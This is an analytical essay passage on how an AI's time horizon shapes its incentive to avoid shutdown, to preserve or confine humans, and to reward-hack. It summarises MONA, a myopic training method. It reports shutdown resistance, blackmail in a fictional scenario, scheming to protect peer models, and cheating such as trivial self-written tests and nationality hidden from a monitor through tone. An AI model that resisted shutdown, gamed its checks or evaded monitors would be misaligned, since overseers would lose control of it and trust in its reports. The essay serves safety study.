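*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) presents a model simple enough that we can calculate how much an agent without such concerns would give up to avoid being shut down. We can apply it to the fishery manager, which earns 1 each season by fishing gently. Suppose that after each season its owners shut it down for good with probability p. The manager can permanently remove this threat, but it would have to spend a whole season doing so, earning nothing that season and losing a further amount C.

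If the manager leaves the switch alone, its future is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). If it removes the threat, its future is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. The gain from removing the threat is therefore

γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) − C.

The table gives the values for a 1% hazard.

| γ | Leave the switch alone | Remove the threat, before C | Gain, before C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.0 | −0.2 |
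| 0.95 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 99.0 | 48.7 |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 999.0 | 908.0 |

At γ = 0.9, the manager would leave the switch alone even if C were zero. At γ = 0.99, it would give up almost 49 seasons' worth of catches to remove the threat. As long as the owners keep control, the hazard limits the manager to an expected 100 seasons of fishing, however patient it is. Removing the threat lifts that limit, so the gain from removing it keeps growing as γ approaches 1.

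When C is zero, the gain becomes positive at γ = 1/(1 + √p), which is about 0.91 for a 1% hazard. That is an effective horizon of 11 seasons, even though the manager could expect to run for about 100. The threshold exists only because removing the threat takes a season. If the manager could remove it instantly and without giving anything up, it would gain at every γ above zero, though at γ = 0.5 the gain would be just 0.02.

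More cautious owners strengthen the incentive. If they raise the hazard to 10%, the gain before C rises to 3.7 at γ = 0.9 and to about 90 at γ = 0.99. Saklakov argues that peace is unstable whenever the gain isn't negative, because humans who expect a confrontation will try to shut the agent down first. In his model, this raises p, which gives the agent more reason to act.

A high hazard of shutdown can also make a fairly patient manager destroy options it would otherwise preserve. At γ = 0.9 with no hazard, fishing gently is worth 10, so the manager doesn't strip the water for an immediate 5. A 12% hazard reduces the value of fishing gently to 4.8, so stripping the water becomes better. If the manager can remove the threat at a loss of less than 4, it will do that and leave the fish alone.

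These results depend on strong assumptions, including that an attempt is certain to succeed. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, then with a 1% hazard and C = 0, an attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 88% at γ = 0.95, 51% at γ = 0.99 or 9% at γ = 0.999. The risk of failure therefore deters moderately patient agents much more than very patient ones.

The agent in the model also has no values apart from its reward. Saklakov represents an agent that cares about people by making C so large that removing the threat is never worthwhile. A real aversion might be finite, and one equivalent to losing 30 seasons would restrain a manager with γ = 0.98, whose gain is about 15, but not one with γ = 0.99. This example quantifies Thornley's worry about weak aversions, which also applies to any fixed penalty for disobedience that designers set without knowing how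 patient the system is.

Saklakov goes further, citing a theorem by Turner and colleagues to claim that almost every reward function gives an agent this incentive. The theorem doesn't show this, because it doesn't account for what the agent would lose in a fight with its owners.

### What a deadline changes

For an agent with a fixed deadline, no discounting and T steps left, removing the hazard is worth

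T − (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ)/p.

The second part is the number of steps the agent can expect to complete if it leaves the hazard in place. The table compares this agent with a discounting agent whose effective horizon is the same length. The table assumes a 1% hazard and ignores the time and resources needed to remove it.

| Length of horizon | Gain with a deadline and no discounting | Gain with discounting and no deadline |
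|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 100 steps | 36.6 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 steps | 900 | 909 |

For short deadlines, doubling the time left roughly quadruples the gain from removing the hazard, because a longer future contains more rewards to lose and more chances to lose them. The gain rises from 0.44 with 10 steps left to 1.8 with 20. If removing the hazard takes one step, as in Saklakov's model, the agent needs at least 15 steps left to benefit.

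The incentive also shrinks towards zero as the deadline approaches. An agent with 1,000 steps to go would gain 900 steps by removing the hazard, but with ten steps to go it would gain less than half a step. A discounting agent has the same incentive at every step.

A deadline helps only if it is part of what the agent values. A manager that gives no weight to anything after season 20 has no reason to try to delay a shutdown scheduled for then. If the owners just announce that they will switch the manager off after 20 seasons, the manager still values what comes after. A manager with γ = 0.9 loses 1.2 by accepting that date, while one with γ = 0.99 loses about 82, so the more patient manager has a strong reason to get the date moved.

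### Agents with little left to lose

An agent's own performance can also cause its shutdown, as when a trading system runs out of money. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents that maximise total reward over a fixed number of rounds but must stop when their budget reaches zero. Such an agent can't lose more than it has, which encourages it to gamble, but the prospect of later rewards encourages it to avoid running out.

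In one example, an assistant can give three kinds of reply. Each reply changes the user's satisfaction, and the user ends the conversation if their satisfaction reaches zero.

| Reply | Possible results | Average | Average if the assistant can lose at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

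With a running total of 10 and one round left, the assistant gives the very detailed answer, because the conversation would end before the rest of a large loss counted. With a low total and many rounds to go, it asks for more detail, which earns little but keeps the conversation going. With a large enough total, it gives the moderate answer, which is best on average.

A short horizon therefore has a drawback as a safety measure. An agent near its end has little reason to resist shutdown, but if its budget is low it may take gambles whose losses fall on someone else. The user still suffers the full −100. Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that a harsher penalty for this outcome wouldn't change the assistant's choice, since the assistant bears at most the first 10 of the loss. The designer would have to make a safe alternative more rewarding, if one exists.

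They also tried a similar problem informally on five language models. Each model started with $1 and chose between a coin that always paid $1 and a coin that was equally likely to win or lose $10. The game ended if the money ran out. With three rounds, gambling first yields $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for starting with the safe coin. With ten rounds, a player who always takes the safe coin finishes with $11, while gambling first yields $10 on average.

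All five models chose the safe coin when there were ten rounds. With three rounds, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) gambled when the prompt allowed them plenty of computation, but chose the safe coin when instructed to reason as little as possible. The two models without extended reasoning also chose the safe coin with three rounds. So the choice depended on both the length of the game and how well a model could plan. Jarne Ornia and colleagues don't present this as a statistical result. The prompt also instructed the models to maximise their expected returns, so the test measures their ability to solve the problem rather than any desire to survive.

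### Do language models resist shutdown?

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran one of the best-known experiments on this question. According to Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they showed each model a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

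Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. With an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if it couldn't finish its task left its rate at 67%. Its rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority over all others.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same setting and concluded that the model was trying to complete what it mistook for its main goal. The model stopped resisting when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Thorstad reports that three leading models also stopped resisting when told exactly how to comply, or when told that a more capable system would replace them.

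The last result is hard to reconcile with a general desire to survive, since a model that valued its survival should resist permanent replacement at least as strongly as an interruption. A desire to finish the current task explains the results better and requires only a short time horizon. When shutdown at the next step is certain, an agent with T steps left gains T − 1 steps by avoiding it. If five problems remain, that is four more answers. But a system with a longer task would have the same kind of reason to resist, so this explanation isn't entirely reassuring. Grok 4's behaviour also shows that an instruction that seems clear to its author may not be enough to prevent resistance.

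Thorstad describes a higher-stakes experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a model can respond to the threat of shutdown with serious misconduct, but the scenario gave it both a motive and a means, so we can't infer how often models would do this in ordinary use.

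How researchers ask about survival can also influence the answer. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) offers models two choices under survival pressure and asks for the thoughts they would show users and the "true inner thoughts" that nobody will know. A separate model then judges whether a wish for self-preservation drove the final decision. Asking for secret thoughts may prompt a model to write a story about an AI with something to hide.

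Developers can also train a model to defend its continued operation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on replies that treat shutdown as a loss of accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work. Another model then questioned the trained models in 36 scenarios, for up to eight turns each, and a separate model scored their self-preservation from 1 to 10. Models trained on replies that gave the AI a personal stake in continuing scored highest. In one conversation that scored 8, the model argued clearly for its own preservation but didn't refuse or deceive. Because the researchers trained this behaviour deliberately, the results show that models can learn such arguments, but not that they develop them unaided.

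Some models also act to protect other models. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports on research in which models schemed and deceived to prevent another system's shutdown. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, notes that this often happens without any explicit incentive. The calculations above can't explain this behavior unless the model's goals somehow depend on the other system, because the option it preserves isn't its own.

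As Thorstad describes it, the Palisade experiment varied the instructions but not the amount of work remaining. Jarne Ornia and colleagues did vary the time horizon, but in a money game where no human was trying to switch anything off. A more direct test would keep the shutdown instruction fixed and change how many problems remained. If models resisted more often with 100 problems left than with two, that would suggest that their time horizon affects their resistance to shutdown. The experimenters would still need to rule out the simpler explanation that a longer list of problems makes the original task look more important than the instruction to stop.

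## Would a far-sighted agent keep humanity's options open, or only its own?

Although a patient agent may resist being shut down, some writers expect a far-sighted AI system to spare humanity out of self-interest. They argue that if the system expects a long future and can't tell what it will need, it has a reason to spare people even if it doesn't care about them.

### Humans as a source of novelty

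The LessWrong essay on optionality makes the fullest case for keeping humanity's options open. A long-lived AI system doesn't know what abilities it will develop, what it will encounter or, if it can rewrite itself, what goals it will have, so any irreversible act might destroy something it later needs. Humans also keep producing discoveries, art and ways of living that the system might not have come up with alone. If it killed them, or forced them all onto one path, it would lose a source of new ideas, some of which might matter a great deal. The essay concludes that such a system should usually leave others alone, and should intervene only when doing nothing would close off more options than intervening would.

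The essay presents this as a strategic argument rather than a moral one, and says humans would lose the protection if they began destroying possibilities faster than they created them. It also acknowledges that optionality has no agreed measure. A system could measure the number of species or cultures, or the rate at which new ideas appear, but it could raise any of these scores without preserving what matters. The essay describes this problem as potentially fatal to its proposal. Two systems that both aim to preserve optionality might still disagree about whether a city contains more of it than the forest it would replace.

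The argument from uncertain goals is weaker than it looks, because such uncertainty supports caution only if the system already wants to get its goals right, and designers would have to give it that aim. A system that wants only paperclips may be unsure how best to make them, which gives it a reason to keep things that could prove useful. But it has no doubt that paperclips are worth making, and if it foresees a change in its goals, it has more reason to prevent the change than to prepare for it.

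### Letters to a future AI

Some writers have addressed the argument to AI systems, in texts they hope will enter training data. Chakrabarti (2025) revised a 2023 open letter by James Miller and colleagues that asks future systems to spare humanity. The letter argues that an AI capable of turning planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now, so it should preserve what it may later value. It might be able to recreate humanity, but this could easily take more resources than leaving people alone, and the recreated humans would be less inclined to trust it. Humans may also think in ways that complement the AI's own thinking, and they would be useful evidence about what other advanced species produced by evolution are like, if the AI ever met one.

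Turchin (2021) points out in *Message to Any Future AI* that an AI that spares humans can change its mind later, but one that kills them can't. As in the marsh example, this is a reason to wait only if the AI may learn something that would alter its decision and doesn't have to give up too much in the meantime. Turchin thinks it would give up very little. He calculates that the atoms in human bodies are worth almost nothing to the AI, and suggests that it devote a millionth of its resources to humanity. For an AI that controlled a galaxy, that would be the energy of about 100,000 stars.

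Both writers add that the AI might be inside a simulation that tests how it treats its makers, or might one day meet aliens who want to know what happened to its makers. Turchin describes a plan that Rolf Nelson proposed in 2007. People would promise that, if they ever built a friendly AI, it would simulate the rogue AIs they might have built instead and switch off any that destroyed the simulated humans. A real rogue AI then couldn't be sure it wasn't simulated.

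A simple calculation shows why this argument can seem powerful. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and must spend a share u of its earnings to keep humans alive. With probability p, it is in a test, and the testers will switch it off before the next step if it kills the humans. The agent does better by sparing them when p is greater than u/γ, where γ is its discount factor. If u is 0.1, p has to exceed 20% at γ = 0.5, 11% at γ = 0.9 and 10% at γ = 0.99, so extra patience makes little difference once the agent is moderately patient. If u is one millionth, a patient agent does better by sparing humans even when p is only slightly above one in a million.

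The possibility of meeting aliens is a much weaker deterrent unless the agent is extremely patient. If each step is a year and the meeting is a million years away, an agent with γ = 0.999 gives it a weight below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. An agent with an effective horizon of a million years would give it a weight of about 37%.

Both versions face the objection that small probabilities may cancel out. A tester could be looking for ruthlessness, and aliens might not care how the AI treated anyone. Turchin considers a similar objection, that the AI would have a reason to kill humans because they might one day rebel. He replies that the AI could make this risk as low as it liked. But the most obvious way to do that is to restrict what humans can do, so his reply supports keeping them alive with less freedom.

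### Would an agent have more options without humans?

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies for far-sighted agents (those with a discount factor γ close to 1) tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

Thorstad considers an argument from the theorems to the conjecture. An agent with more resources can pursue more options, and if it takes those resources from humans, they can't use them to close its options. He replies, as he did about robbing a bank, that an agent may not want options enough to cause a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about nation-states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor because they may give some weight to the welfare of people in other states. That reason wouldn't apply to an agent that gave humans no weight, which would spare them only if they were useful to it or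 too difficult to remove.

Thorstad also cites Gallow, who doubts that removing humans would leave an agent with more choices. Other agents tend to force decisions on it, so it might face fewer in a future without humans. An agent may also tend to choose acts that *allow* more choices without choosing acts that *guarantee* them. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Suppose the game has at most ten rounds and the agent is equally likely to adopt any plan. Ten of its eleven possible plans begin with roulette, although playing all ten rounds leaves it only a 16% chance of surviving. A bias towards having more choices later therefore doesn't show that an agent will protect itself, let alone that it will exterminate humanity to do so.

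Gallow's argument is a good reason to doubt the conjecture, but it gives less support to the hope that an agent would keep humans around, because an agent can face more decisions without being better off. For example, a shopkeeper who deals with burglars every night has more decisions to make than one who doesn't, but would prefer to have no burglars.

POWER avoids this problem because it measures the best results an agent can get rather than how many decisions it faces. The villagers in the fishery can increase the manager's POWER if they repair its nets, and reduce it if they might cut them. Gallow observes that when power means the ability to pursue one's own ends, an agent's power and humanity's need not be zero-sum. But this doesn't settle whether humans would help or hinder a particular agent, or how much the agent would give up to keep them.

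### Paying for humanity's upkeep

In a toy case with illustrative numbers, an agent cares nothing for humans but believes there is a 1% chance that they will yield a benefit of 1,000 after 50 steps. Until then, it must spend a fixed amount on their upkeep at every step. If it stops, humanity dies out and the agent loses any chance of the benefit.

The expected benefit is worth 10γ⁵⁰ today. An upkeep of c per step for 50 steps is worth c(1 − γ⁵⁰)/(1 − γ).

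| γ | Expected benefit | Total upkeep at 0.1 per step | Total upkeep at 0.3 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 2.98 |
| 0.99 | 6.05 | 3.95 | 11.85 |
| 0.999 | 9.51 | 4.88 | 14.64 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

At an upkeep of 0.1, the agent lets humanity die out if γ is 0.9 and preserves it if γ is 0.99. It switches at about γ = 0.976, an effective horizon of 41 steps. At an upkeep of 0.3, the agent lets humanity die out however patient it is. The expected benefit never exceeds 10, so even a perfectly patient agent won't accept an upkeep above 0.2 per step.

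Danger can undo the effect of patience. If an agent with γ = 0.999 also faces a hazard of more than about 2.3% per step, perhaps from a rival system, it discounts the benefit so heavily that even an upkeep of 0.1 is too much. Turchin thinks the most dangerous AI would be one that has started to improve itself but isn't yet superintelligent, partly because it would be under strong pressure from competitors. Such a system would probably also have to give up more to keep humans. If it were confined to Earth, it would compete with them for much of the land and energy available to it, whereas an AI that had spread through the solar system could leave Earth alone and lose little, since the planet receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

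Even when the agent decides to preserve humanity, it has a reason to do so for only 50 steps. In 99 cases out of 100, it then learns that the benefit isn't coming and has no further use for humans. In the remaining case, it has already received the benefit.

One could reply in defense of the optionality essay that humans produce novelty continually, rather than offering a single prize. Suppose that what they produce at each step is worth 0.2 to the agent on average. If the agent benefits immediately, it should accept an upkeep of 0.1 per step for as long as this continues, whatever its γ. If it has to wait 50 steps for each benefit, it should accept the upkeep only if γ is above 0.986. Such an agent treats humans as an investment with a regular return, and it would stop supporting them once it could produce the same things itself with fewer resources.

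### Alive, free or on file

An agent that wants humans to survive doesn't necessarily want them to be free, because free people could close its options by switching it off or building a rival. Suppose that in the toy case, with an upkeep of 0.1, free humans have a 0.1% chance per step of causing the agent a loss of 100. This adds an expected loss of 0.1 per step, equivalent to doubling their upkeep. The agent could avoid the risk by confining them. It could also let them die and store a detailed record of humanity. Suppose the record is half as likely to yield the benefit but requires only 0.001 per step. The table shows the net value of each choice, compared with keeping nothing.

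| γ | Free humans | Confined humans | A record of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1.94 | −0.94 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | −1.85 | 2.10 | 2.99 |
| 0.999 | −0.25 | 4.63 | 4.71 |

In all three rows, the agent does best by keeping the record. This preserves an option that could be valuable, but the agent still lets every human die.

*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar prediction about an AI that wanted to preserve its own history. The AI might store people's brains, or a digital file of how their atoms were arranged. If it wanted interesting minds to study, it could almost certainly build more interesting ones than ours from the same matter. The page's most plausible scenario for humanity living on, which the page doesn't present as a happy ending, is that aliens buy a copy of the record and run digital humans for their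 own purposes.

The letters to future AI allow the same outcome. One of Turchin's section headings is "Kill us in reversible way", and Chakrabarti asks an AI determined to replace humanity to first make sure that it can restore the Earth. Both requests would preserve the AI's option to bring humans back, but the dead couldn't exercise that option themselves, just as the villagers in the fishery couldn't take down the manager's fence.

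The best reply is that the agent can't get the same benefits from prisoners or from a file. The optionality essay argues that coercion closes off paths people would otherwise have explored, so an agent that wants novelty should avoid it. In the toy case, if the other numbers stay the same, leaving humans free becomes the best choice at γ = 0.99 once free humans have more than about a 1.8% chance of yielding the benefit. At γ = 0.999, the threshold is about 1.5%. So an agent could have a selfish reason to leave people free, and patience can strengthen it. But its decision would depend on how useful and how dangerous it believed free people to be. To protect human options whatever the agent believes about this, designers would have to make those options part of its goals.

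The essay's policy also limits human freedom. Under this policy, the AI would tolerate local mistakes but intervene against a civilisation that was building a single dominant system. Humans might then keep most of their liberties but lose the ability to replace the AI watching over them.

A. Nobody, an essayist who expects a superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity, thinks people could realistically survive an AI devoted to a single task only as its caretakers and last line of defence. The AI could keep them alive for that purpose without giving them any say in what it did.

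### Who will hold the option later?

Even if an agent leaves people formally free, they may not be able to use their options. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this problem in a different context. It responds to the argument that humanity should avoid extinction so that wiser descendants can decide whether its future is worth having, and end it if it goes badly. The essay argues that in the worst futures, people are very unlikely to have both the power and the will to end it.

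The essay quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who think that most of the harm we should expect from the future comes from worlds run by indifferent or malicious agents, whose decisions would be worse than ours. It also quotes Lukas Gloor, who observes that if thoughtful altruists end up in control, they will already have averted most bad futures. Gloor still gives option value some weight, because even careful people may still have harm to prevent and will know more than we do.

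The same problem affects humans who live under a powerful AI. Suppose the AI leaves their off switch in place but controls the news they receive and the networks they would need to organise. It could honestly report that it had removed none of their options. But if using the switch in time would save them from a loss of 1,000, and they have only a 1% chance of managing it, the switch is worth at most 10 to them.

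An AI that keeps its own options open also helps people less than they might expect. A commenter on the forum essay says the option value argument works best for a person whose own options stay open, because others may not choose as that person would. The commenter imagines paperclip maximisers that postpone converting the universe while they consider whether to make the paperclips green or blue, or to make staples instead. Humans would survive during this delay and might find a way to defend themselves. But the maximisers could learn a great deal about paperclips and staples without finding any reason to spare humans.

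## Can a capable AI be trained to be short-sighted?

The agents in the last two sections resist shutdown, remove threats and confine people because of rewards they expect later. A system that ignored later rewards would not have this reason, so some researchers have considered making AI systems short-sighted.

*Open Problems with Myopia* argues that short-sightedness could make an AI safer. An agent that never gives up anything now for something later won't spend a step gaining control that it could use only afterwards. It also won't behave well in training just so that it can pursue other aims after its release, because that deception means giving up reward now for reward later. The essay's main example is a system that imitates a human one step at a time. A far-sighted imitator might give the human a needlessly simple plan, because a person following a simple plan is easier to imitate,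 but a myopic imitator would gain nothing by doing so.

But the same indifference to the future makes a myopic agent careless. At γ = 0, the fishery manager catches all the fish and destroys its own options along with the villagers'. A short-sighted system therefore needs another source of foresight to be useful.

### An overseer who looks ahead

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose getting foresight from an overseer. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes how reinforcement learning gives credit to actions.

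In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training algorithm credits each action with its own reward and the rewards that follow. If an action earns nothing itself but makes a large reward possible three steps later, training makes that action more likely. Agents can learn to plan this way, but they can also learn reward hacking, earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with hacks that need at least two steps, such as blocking a sensor and then exploiting the gap. Training reinforces such a strategy even if no one understands it.

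MONA trains each action using only the reward for that action, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. The overseer adds a second reward, called approval, for how much the action seems to improve the agent's prospects. The overseer has to judge this without seeing what the action leads to. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval.

Suppose an overseer in the fishery sets its approval equal to the discounted value of later catches, assuming the manager will fish gently whenever the stock is healthy. The table compares overseers with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5.

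| Action | Reward now | Approval (overseer's γ = 0.9) | Total | Approval (overseer's γ = 0.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish gently | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Overfish | 1.5 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Catch everything | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The manager is equally myopic in both cases, since it only compares one season's totals. It fishes gently for the patient overseer and catches everything for the impatient one. Its behavior now depends on how far ahead the overseer looks and whose options the overseer counts. The manager has a reason to leave the villagers' access alone only if the overseer's approval takes that access into account.

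Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but nothing later, whereas an ordinarily trained agent also has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. They also show that myopic training needn't limit performance. If approval equals the future reward a human expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and it performs perfectly if the expert does. A real overseer can only estimate these values, so the agent's foresight depends on how good the estimates are.

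### Three ways to cheat

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments where their baseline, ordinary reinforcement learning, learns to cheat. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in that the baseline's training passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

In the coding task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. On a sorting problem, it tested its code only on a list already in order, and the code returned the list unchanged. The agent did well on its own tests but badly on hidden ones.

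Both methods graded trivial tests well because the tests were correct. The ordinary agent had an incentive to write them because they made the next step easy. MONA removes that incentive by ignoring the next step when it adjusts the current one. The MONA agent scored lower on the measured reward but higher on the hidden tests. The researchers had to prompt the model to act like a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it much.

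In the loan task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that an applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent learned to convey it through tone instead. In one pair of summaries, it described a Welsh woman's finances favourably and an English woman's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the applicants' nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same.

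A correct loan decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The MONA agent averaged close to that, and the ordinary agent scored higher. MONA therefore reduced performance here, but the agent lost only the points it could have earned by discriminating.

Camera Dropbox is a game on a small grid, in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the agent should earn 1 and stop. But it can първо push a box in front of the camera and then get two boxes into the hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. The researchers also retrained an agent that always blocked the camera, using MONA. It stopped blocking the camera about as quickly as a new agent learned the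 task.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from the data Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the job as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the job 99.9% of the time.

A fourth environment, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, produced no clear result. Farquhar and colleagues expected the agents to collude under ordinary reinforcement learning, but the agents never consistently did, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent. The three successful tests are good evidence that the mechanism works when the cheating needs several steps and the overseer's judgement is sound. They are weaker evidence about long, realistic projects, because both language-model tasks had only two steps.

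### When approval lets the cheating back in

MONA needs an overseer who judges whether an action looks sensible, rather than how it turned out. Farquhar and colleagues tried a shortcut in the loan task: they gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it make the decision, and used its score as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to reveal nationality to the frozen copy through the summary's tone. Training was still myopic, but the approval made the summary's reward depend on the outcome, so cheating was rewarded again.

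A better-informed overseer can have the same problem. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well each summary would do, traders might spot the coded nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then unknowingly approve the trick. Approval is safest when overseers ask whether an action would help them complete the task themselves, but this also restricts the agent most. Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers will often do better to predict how useful the action will be to the agent, without watching what the agent does next.

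Approval doesn't have to be perfect. When the researchers added random errors to the approval in Camera Dropbox, the one-step agent did the job less reliably, but they could still find a somewhat longer horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task.

Heath replaced the accurate approval in Camera Dropbox with predictions from simple statistical models. One model predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted how likely it was to lead to cheating. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the job only 11.9% of the time. Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The training runs were also short, with at most 3,072 steps compared with about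 a million in the original, and Heath ran most configurations only once.

The experiment also doesn't test MONA's main promise, which is to prevent cheating that nobody knows how to detect, because Heath's overseer learned from examples of cheating.

### Does myopic training produce a myopic agent?

MONA removes an incentive to learn multi-step cheating, but it doesn't determine how the trained system reasons. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that if developers succeed in giving a model a lasting character, the model may pursue long plans that its reinforcement learning didn't encourage.

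*Open Problems with Myopia* raises the possibility that an agent may plan for the future even if it cares only about its current reward. Suppose that pressing a button earns an agent 1 in this episode and takes 10 from it in the next. A myopic agent should press, but it may reason that its predecessors thought exactly as it does. If it presses, they probably pressed too, and it has already lost 10. If it refrains, they probably refrained too, and it has lost nothing. Refraining then looks better by 9, even though the agent gives the next episode no weight.

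Uncertainty about the date can have the same effect. Suppose that pressing the button takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it has reached. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past step 1,000, its own expected loss is greater than 1, so it won't press. Similarly, a system that can't tell whether it is still in training might behave deceptively for a reward it could be about to receive.

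Both arguments require an agent that reasons carefully about copies of itself or about where it is in time. A commenter on the essay thinks that the usual training methods discourage reasoning about copies, because they reward agents for acting selfishly in situations that involve them. The commenter expects an agent's past and future selves to cooperate more if developers select whole policies rather than reinforcing single actions.

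*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) had already reported this in simple agents. At each step, an agent could cooperate with its future self or defect. Defecting raised its current reward by 0.5 and lowered its next reward by 1, so an agent that always defected would get −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperated would get 0. The experiments used agents trained with γ = 0, which ought to defect.

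With a standard learning algorithm, the agents did defect. The researchers then trained many agents side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that tended to cooperate usually had higher rewards at each comparison, because their own earlier cooperation had increased their later rewards, so cooperators spread. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even though no agent's learning rule gave any weight to future rewards.

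Agents sometimes learned to cooperate even without selection between them. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates how good each action is, again with γ = 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It seldom changed its action, so it mostly cooperated just after cooperating, when rewards were high. It then wrongly credited those rewards to its current action rather than the previous one.

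Moving agents between copies of the environment greatly reduced the problem, because each agent's investment then benefited whichever agent came next. But the remedy didn't work well in a simulation of news recommendation. There, selecting the most accurate recommendation systems produced systems that changed their users' interests faster and further.

These were tiny agents in artificial environments. Still, a company that trained several versions of a system with MONA and kept the one that earned the most over three months would be applying the same kind of selection.

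A perfectly myopic agent could also have the wrong goal. At every step, it might want not to press the button. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that any sequence of actions is consistent with some short-sighted goal, so knowing that a system is myopic does not show that it is safe.

### Large steps, approved power and long projects

An agent with a one-step horizon can still do harm if the step is large enough. The fishery manager can catch every fish in a single season. In the coding task, an agent can cheat within its second step by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and MONA does nothing to prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep steps well below the size at which one could do unacceptable harm. They don't know how small the steps would have to be for systems far more capable than people.

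MONA also allows an agent to gather options if the overseer approves. An overseer who wants a research project to succeed might reasonably approve requests for more computing power, wider permissions or a reserve of money, since these help with almost any task. The agent then learns to acquire them. The overseer at least has a chance to notice each request, which may not be true of power gained through a hidden plan. But an overseer who approves a hundred small requests may never consider how much control the agent has gained in total.

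The agent also has an incentive to influence the approval. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an agent plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. If the overseer reads the propaganda, it may persuade them. If they don't read it, they can't judge what effect the novel will have. An overseer who rejects anything they can't judge restricts the agent to actions with simple, immediate benefits.

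Such restrictions limit what a system can do. Customers will pay for a system that can complete a project over several days, and a straightforward way to train one is to reward it for the finished project. Longer planning can also produce better ideas than any overseer would approve. In a match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder at first but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would have great difficulty producing such a move, because the move's value surprised human experts.

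They also describe a version of MONA with an adjustable horizon, in which training credits each action with rewards from the next few steps. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon tended to improve performance but made cheating more common. A developer under competitive pressure will see the improvement at once and may never detect the cheating, so it will be tempted to keep lengthening the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to need it.

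### How far ahead do language models look?

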